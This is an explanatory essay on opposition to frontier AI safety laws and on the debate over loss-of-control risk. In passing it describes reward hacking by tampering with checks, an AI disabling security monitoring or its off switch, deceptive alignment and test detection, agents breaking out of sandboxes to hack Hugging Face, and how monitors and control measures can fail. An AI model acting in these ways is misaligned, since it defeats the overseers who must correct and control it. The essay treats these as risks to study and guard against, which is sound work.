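# Opposition to AI Safety Regulation: The Arguments Against It and How Advocates Can Respond

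## What autonomy risk is, what the laws require and who opposes them

Since 2024, legislators in Europe and several American states have written safety rules for companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. One risk the rules address is autonomy risk, also called loss-of-control risk, which is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, and cause serious harm or escape human control. Advocates want binding rules on frontier models to address this risk. Opponents object to such rules for reasons ranging from disbelief in the danger to concern about paperwork.

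In autonomy risk, an AI system causes an outcome that nobody wants. A small case would be a company telling an AI system to speed up its servers, and the system switching off the security monitoring because monitoring slows the servers down. People also use "AI safety" to refer to misuse, bias and job loss. If a person asks a model for help making a nerve agent and gets it, that is misuse, and the model did what its user wanted. A hiring tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group is biased. A bank that replaces its call centre with software causes job loss.

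Many opponents accept rules on the other three. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the state's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, the same month he signed bills against election deepfakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), one of his complaints was that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used for critical decisions. That is an argument for regulating uses of AI, where a person or company is plainly responsible.

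The laws separate autonomy risk from misuse less cleanly. The central term in California's later law, SB 53, is "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. The weapons clause is about misuse and the evasion clause is about autonomy. The crime clause could cover either, since a criminal might start an agent and leave it to run unsupervised. So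 a legislator who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still vote for SB 53 because of the weapons clause, and an opponent who refutes the loss-of-control argument has addressed only part of the law.

### Why the question arises

A conventional program does what its programmers wrote, line by line, and when it fails somebody can look for the faulty line. Developers of a language model instead start with billions of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random, and have the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next predictions a little better. In a second stage, the developers give the model tasks and reinforce the answers that people, or other programs, score highly. The developers discover the resulting behaviour by testing, because nobody wrote it into the model.

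A model can learn the wrong behavior from the way it is scored in training. If developers reward a model when the software it writes passes a set of checks, the model can earn the reward by writing good software or by tampering with the checks. Training reinforces whichever of these the model tried and was rewarded for. This can create a mismatch between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users want it to do, which researchers call misalignment.

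For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, this is mostly a nuisance, because a person reads the answer before anything happens. But models now also work as agents that run for hours, execute code, use the web and a company's internal systems, and take far more steps than anyone reads. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei notes that four years ago models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. He thinks serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind" the cyber risks that models already pose. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells frontier models and funds political advocacy on AI, so he has a commercial stake in how the rules turn out.

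Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Testers can only try the situations they think of, and models behave differently in different settings. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. This does not mean that any model will escape human control, but engineers cannot rule it out by reading the code, as they might for a lift controller.

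### What the laws ask of a developer

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American texts. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modifications of such models. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused in certain ways, or other harms of comparable gravity. One of those ways was a model acting with limited human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer could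 not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's own control. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which they had no way to do. But the bill required them to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which is much harder to promise than shutting down their own copies. The law firm Pillsbury put the fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, a first fine could have reached about $10 million. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, describes these as fines for violations after harm has occurred.

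Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was its size threshold. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", when smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Yet SB 53, which became law a year later, kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and changed the duties instead. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models may one day need further legislation.

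SB 53 is a transparency law that requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, but does not require approval before release. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models it runs only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must publish a much less detailed report. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks who report serious dangers or violations.

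The two California bills differ most in who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company's own policy allowed it. Under SB 53, the company writes the policy, so it can comply by faithfully following an undemanding one. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the company departs from its policy, fails to publish it, misleads the public about it or hides an incident.

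The incident rules are also narrower than they appear. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control but hurt nobody, the developer would normally have to report it only under a separate clause. That clause covers models that use deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this behavior.

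The bill's backers accepted some of this narrowness to get it passed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they gave up independent audits from 2030, a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers are covered, all "to address opposition concerns".

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs from California's law by giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, requiring large developers to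 register with the state and pay for the office that oversees them, and exempting universities doing academic research.

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It is the first American law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The auditor does not have to certify that the model is safe.

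The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

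| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Highest fine | Exemptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, yearly audit, incident reports in 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Harm from information already public |
| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, report with each model, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Information already public; lawful federal activity |
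| New York RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours and registration every two years | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53, plus academic research at universities |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages, January 2027 and 2028) | As in SB 53 | As in RAISE, with yearly registration and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53 |
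| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (from August 2025) | All providers; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and copyright policy; above the line, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Open-source models escape some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk |

All three state laws give developers 24 hours to alert the authorities to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a shorter deadline than for other incidents. The laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one.

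None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get a government's permission before releasing a model. Some advocates now want something closer to that, with mandatory testing by outsiders before release and government power to block the release. Amodei proposes this for models above a computing threshold, to address four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He compares it to the certification of aircraft.

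### Who opposes these laws, and why

Some opponents doubt the risk itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that today's language models lack the understanding and planning that a loss of control would require. People who hold this view see even a law that is easy to comply with as a waste, because they think the danger is imaginary. A narrower bill will not win them over, but evidence about how models behave in ordinary use might.

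Others object that several of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or some firms in it, shapes the rules to serve its own interests. This charge concerns motive and could be true even if the danger is real. The simplest version is that big firms use safety rules to crush small ones. The state laws count against that version because most of their duties fall only on firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

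Objections about cost have done the most to change the text of the laws. Critics object to the price of compliance and the burden on open-weight developers, and they suspect that the rules will amount to safety theatre, meaning tests or paperwork that take time and money without making anything safer. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. People who object on these grounds can bargain, and the histories of SB 53 and RAISE consist largely of such bargaining.

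Some opponents also argue that rules that slow American developers help Chinese ones take the lead, and that different rules in every state are worse than a single national set. They tend to favour preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A bipartisan House proposal would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Preemption also appeals to some people who want regulation. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that rules on frontier models belonged with the federal government.

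One person can hold several of these reasons at once. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* calls the fear of AI killing people a category error, suggests that some of those spreading it stand to profit from regulation, warns against rules that would protect incumbents from start-ups, and ends with the danger of China winning. Answering one of these points is unlikely to change the mind of Andreessen, or of anyone who argues similarly, because the others remain.

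Accepting the risk also does not commit anyone to a particular law. Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed another within a year. Amodei held that transparency was the right policy when the nature of the danger was unclear, and now calls it insufficient. To support a bill, a person who accepts the risk must also believe that the bill's duties would make the harm less likely, that this legislature is the right one to impose them, and that waiting would be worse. An engineer might think loss of control quite probable and still oppose SB 53 because they believe a published framework would do nothing to prevent it.

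## The case that AI will stay under human control

Some opponents of regulation doubt that AI could escape human control. Their simplest argument is that an AI would need hostile impulses to turn against people, and it is hard to see where those would come from. Nobody worries that a robot vacuum cleaner will turn on its owner, because nothing in the machine could make it want to. A language model is much more complicated, but its developers train it to follow instructions, and customers pay for a product that does what they ask.

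This argument rebuts the film scenario in which a machine becomes conscious and hates people. Most advocates worry about systems that could cause harm without malice, such as one that switches off security monitoring to speed up the servers.

Training can also produce unwanted motives in more ways than the vacuum cleaner comparison suggests. Rewards can reinforce bad habits by mistake, and a model learns to imitate human writing, in which people lie, cling to life and scheme for power. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether models behave in these ways.

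### LeCun on intelligence and the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun makes a better version of the argument that AI will have no motive to take control. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because humans happen to have both. Humans evolved this drive because, among social primates, individuals who gained status left more descendants. AI systems have no such history, and engineers choose their objectives. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent, mostly solitary and uninterested in dominating one another.

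The standard reply is that a machine could seek power without any instinct for it. Agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those subgoals help with almost any aim. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated it to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019 with the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

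Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability *p* that a person switches it off on the way. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch without losing points, its expected score is 1, so it does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is above zero. LeCun answered that competent engineers would change the objective. If they deduct *c* points for tampering with the switch, the expected score from tampering falls to 1 − *c*, and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*.

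LeCun and Russell disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun expects developers to add the right penalties as they discover problems. Russell worries that they will miss some, and that a capable enough system will find the gap before they do.

LeCun also thinks people are frightened of the wrong kind of AI system. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to work at his start-up, AMI Labs, on "world models", which are meant to predict how their surroundings will change. He therefore has a commercial interest in the limits of language models, just as Amodei has one in their power.

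Recent progress has led LeCun to narrow his claims a little. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI advances gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. He repeated his view that today's AI only replays what people already know, but made an exception for mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The software exception may weaken his argument, because an agent that is good at finding flaws in code may also be good at finding flaws in the code that confines it.

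In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were totally preventable. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run untrusted software. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also blamed OpenAI. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the company had run foolish experiments that encouraged the agents to do whatever they wanted.

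Their account may well be right, and it rules out a machine that formed its own plans. But a system that breaks into another company to complete its task is close to what advocates mean by autonomy risk. LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Governments set and enforce the standards for jets, so a person could accept everything LeCun says about motives and still want binding rules for AI.

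### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the Princeton doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that people will stay in control of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they present their forecast as the middle of the range of possible outcomes rather than a certainty.

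Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Losing control would require a very capable system to acquire a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think the first step is unstoppable. They hope to prevent the second through alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from acquiring that power in the first place. A model may produce brilliant plans for running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until a utility connects it.

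They also doubt that AI will far surpass people, because they think AI should be compared with people who are using AI. In chess the human partner adds almost nothing, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. The one about persuasion matters a lot because a system that could talk its operators into anything would get around most other safeguards.

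The distinction between capability and power is weakest in computing, because a brilliant hacker can take access that nobody offered, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. A grid planner, however brilliant, still needs a utility to hand over the controls.

### How fast AI spreads

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to learn how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They compare AI to electricity, which had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from electric power.

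Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Elsewhere, AI can be widely used but only for a small share of work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

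Organizations can also adopt AI without replacing people. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI, said that people should stop training radiologists.

Software development has moved much faster. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest, a view that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of how much code models now write. In May 2026, the pair and three colleagues wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that there was mounting evidence that agents could work almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks.

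Narayanan still holds the theory, but he has stated a condition for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a published talk to machine-learning researchers, he said that the theory holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is not losing much sleep over it. He and Kapoor are also wary of sudden changes of mind in either direction. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers, they objected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

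Some critics, such as the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accept that AI's economic effects will be gradual but reject the inference that AI will therefore be a tool people can control without any technical breakthrough. She thinks the policy advice may still be right for other reasons. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there, and thinks it would be wrong for responsible sceptics to dismiss the people who expect superintelligence soon.

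The average pace of AI adoption across the economy may be the wrong measure for loss of control, because AI companies are the first to use their own models, and they use them for software and AI research, where the models are improving fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and less while companies develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in OpenAI's own sandboxes, so hospitals' caution in adopting AI did nothing to prevent the break-in.

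### Control without alignment

Discussions of control often focus on either making the AI system itself trustworthy or having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think both methods have a limited role. If a person must approve every action, automation loses most of its value, and the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor put more faith in the many methods in between, most of which engineers already use for other things.

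In the earlier example, an AI system is told to speed up a company's servers. The principle of least privilege, which comes from cybersecurity, limits the system's access to what the job requires, which excludes the security monitoring controls. An audit before installation checks whether the system takes reckless shortcuts. A circuit breaker stops it if, say, the error rate passes a set limit, and a fail-safe then returns the servers to their old settings. A simpler and more reliable program can monitor the system and alert a person when something looks odd. None of these methods requires knowing what the system is "really" trying to do.

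Companies still have to use the methods for controlling AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect self-interest to be much of the reason they do, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. But they also write that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, so the outcome depended on a regulator's power to take cars off the road as well as on the market.

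Competition can also weaken safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in industrial history, and cite meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say these races ended when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of their carelessness, and they favor the same approach for AI, one sector at a time.

That works well for an AI system in a cockpit or a clinic, which already has a regulator. It is less clear who would regulate a general-purpose agent working inside the company that built it, outside the authority of aviation and medical regulators. SB 53 tries to fill this gap by requiring large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. A company that enforces least privilege may also lose sales to one that does not, because an agent that can reach a customer's email, files and bank account is more useful than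 one that cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this temptation but expect the added danger to restrain it.

### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk might be zero and research could find that out. They count catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. An asteroid strike can be speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so measurements can't settle it.

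Their main reason is that organisations trust a system with large jobs only after it has done well at small ones. A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor question how such a system would ever get the chance. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

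This filter depends on the system behaving the same way in small jobs as in large ones. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every early test, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider the problem serious, but call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect. They can also use AI to help detect deception, and measures such as limited permissions still work when deception goes unnoticed.

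How reassuring this is depends on whether detection improves faster than deception, which the argument about adoption cannot settle. Models that recognise tests weaken the filter even if none of them is scheming. The asteroid comparison is also a little too reassuring. Astronomers had one asteroid to track and knew how to measure its path, but each new AI model is different, and nobody has a reliable way to assess even the current ones.

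Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policies based on multiplying a guessed probability of AI catastrophe by an enormous loss, because there are no past cases or precise models from which to estimate that probability. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck. The objection is fair, and it applies as much to anyone who claims to know that the risk is negligible as to anyone who claims to know that it is 10%.

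### The harm that drastic measures could do

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two policy strategies, in an argument that does not depend on proving that AI is safe. Under nonproliferation, governments limit who can have powerful AI, for instance by requiring a licence to build it or banning open-weight models. Under resilience, society prepares to absorb shocks from any source, with better cybersecurity, early warning systems and more widely available tools for defenders.

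"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful models) makes people less safe. Fewer companies would control the technology, and many products would depend on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of those products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Only those companies' employees would have the access needed for serious safety research. Hospitals and software companies could lose tools for finding their own security flaws, while determined attackers could still train their own models.

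They also argue that the state should not restrict people's liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, and those scholars had no commercial interest in defeating the bill.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it is not. So they look first for measures that help in either case, including transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Those are the main elements of SB 53. An opponent who fully accepts *AI as Normal Technology* has good reason to fight licensing or a ban on open-weight models, but little reason to fight a transparency law.

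The journalist Derek Thompson accepted only part of the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but not that its dangers did, because AI develops abilities that its makers do not foresee. He thought this could justify government power to keep dangerous products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process.

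Their reply draws on history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption controls, and online banking now depends on encryption. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the best models within months.

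In an essay mostly about misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor concede two points that matter for autonomy risk. The first is that an attacker does not have to wait for AI to spread slowly through organisations before doing harm. The same would be true of an AI system that escaped its developer's control, so slow adoption offers little protection against either. The second is that American governments have neglected resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. If Congress will not fund better defences for hospitals and power grids, resilience is a good policy that nobody is carrying out, and advocates can reasonably ask what should happen in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures, but they warn that failure to invest may eventually force governments into them.

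Proposals differ a great deal even on their scale. They put voluntary testing before release near the mild end and think it could give defenders time to prepare. A requirement for government permission before every release is near the other end. Amodei's proposal for mandatory outside testing, with a power to block releases, falls somewhere between. Its exact place would depend on how often governments used that power and who could appeal.

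### Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

If one AI system went wrong, the many others might stop it. In a 2024 interview with Time, LeCun compared this to policing, with better-behaved and more capable AI systems bringing down the bad ones. Human societies already rely on something similar, since no one person or company can easily overpower all the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest version of the argument, recommending that reliable AI systems be used to supervise less reliable ones.

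Amodei answered this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that people vary enormously, but AI companies train their systems with broadly similar methods, which may fail in the same way at the same time. Many systems may also be based on a few underlying models.

How much extra AI monitors help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one action in a thousand. If they always fail together, all three will miss one in ten, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Real systems will fall somewhere between these two cases.

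Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison with Windows worms to argue for more developers and more open models, which would make AI systems more varied. This would help much less if the new companies all used the same training methods, or trained their models on the outputs of a leading one. Researchers could test how much the systems differ by checking whether models from different companies fail on the same cases. Even systems that differ would not guarantee much safety for people, because rival systems might hold one another in check for reasons unrelated to human safety.

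### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sought to explain this disagreement by emailing about 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

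Field found that respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool. Its members tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own and prove hard to control. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

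| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level or better AI in science is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
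| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are surprisingly close on self-preservation, the subject of LeCun's argument with Russell, but much further apart on whether people could turn an AI system off. Many academics and engineers seem to expect that AI systems will develop some drive to keep running and that people will be able to stop them anyway. If so, evidence about whether the controls work may matter more than arguments about machines' motives.

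Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

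The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern about AI could also be the cause of the knowledge, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. It also predates AI agents that routinely work for hours at a time, so the 42% who thought such advanced AI too far off to worry about might answer differently today.

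Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one might expect a larger effect if unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main obstacle to concern. Unfamiliarity cannot explain LeCun's view, because he argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019 and remains unconvinced.

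## The case that the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving

Many opponents focus less on whether AI could escape human control than on the people who say it could. Some argue that safety rules would help the leading AI companies by burdening their rivals. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, or that political groups have organised the alarm. Whether these charges are true is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous.

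### How a safety rule can help the company it regulates

When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes in 2009, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the law and its main rivals opposed it. The rivals argued that limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from Marlboro, Philip Morris's leading brand. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture suspect them of a similar motive. But cigarettes cause cancer regardless of what Philip Morris hoped to gain, so a company's self-interest in regulation doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated.

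Regulatory capture can work through costs that do not grow with company size. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, paperwork and testing. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 25% for a start-up that brings in $20 million. The large company may be happy to pay if the expense makes the start-up quit.

A law can also require what some companies already do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks before SB 53 required large developers to write one, so complying took them less work than it would take a competitor without one.

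Open-weight models are the most sensitive case. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money by charging for access to models they keep on their own computers, and a good model that anyone can download for free pushes their prices down. A rule that holds developers responsible for every copy of a model would be fairly easy for these companies to follow but nearly impossible for an open-weight developer.

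David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made this argument against Anthropic. In July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said this would be fatal to American open-source AI, because American companies such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, he said, "doesn't want to have the competition". The dispute was mainly about copying rather than safety rules, but Anthropic would have the same commercial incentive in both cases.

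### Who supported the bills, and whom they exempt

If the biggest developers had wanted SB 1047 to hurt small competitors, most of them should have supported it, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, opposed it.

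This record is hard to reconcile with a plot by the whole industry. It is still consistent with a narrower charge against Anthropic, which went on to endorse SB 53 in 2025. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also have endorsed the bill, so we can infer little about Anthropic's reasons from the endorsement.

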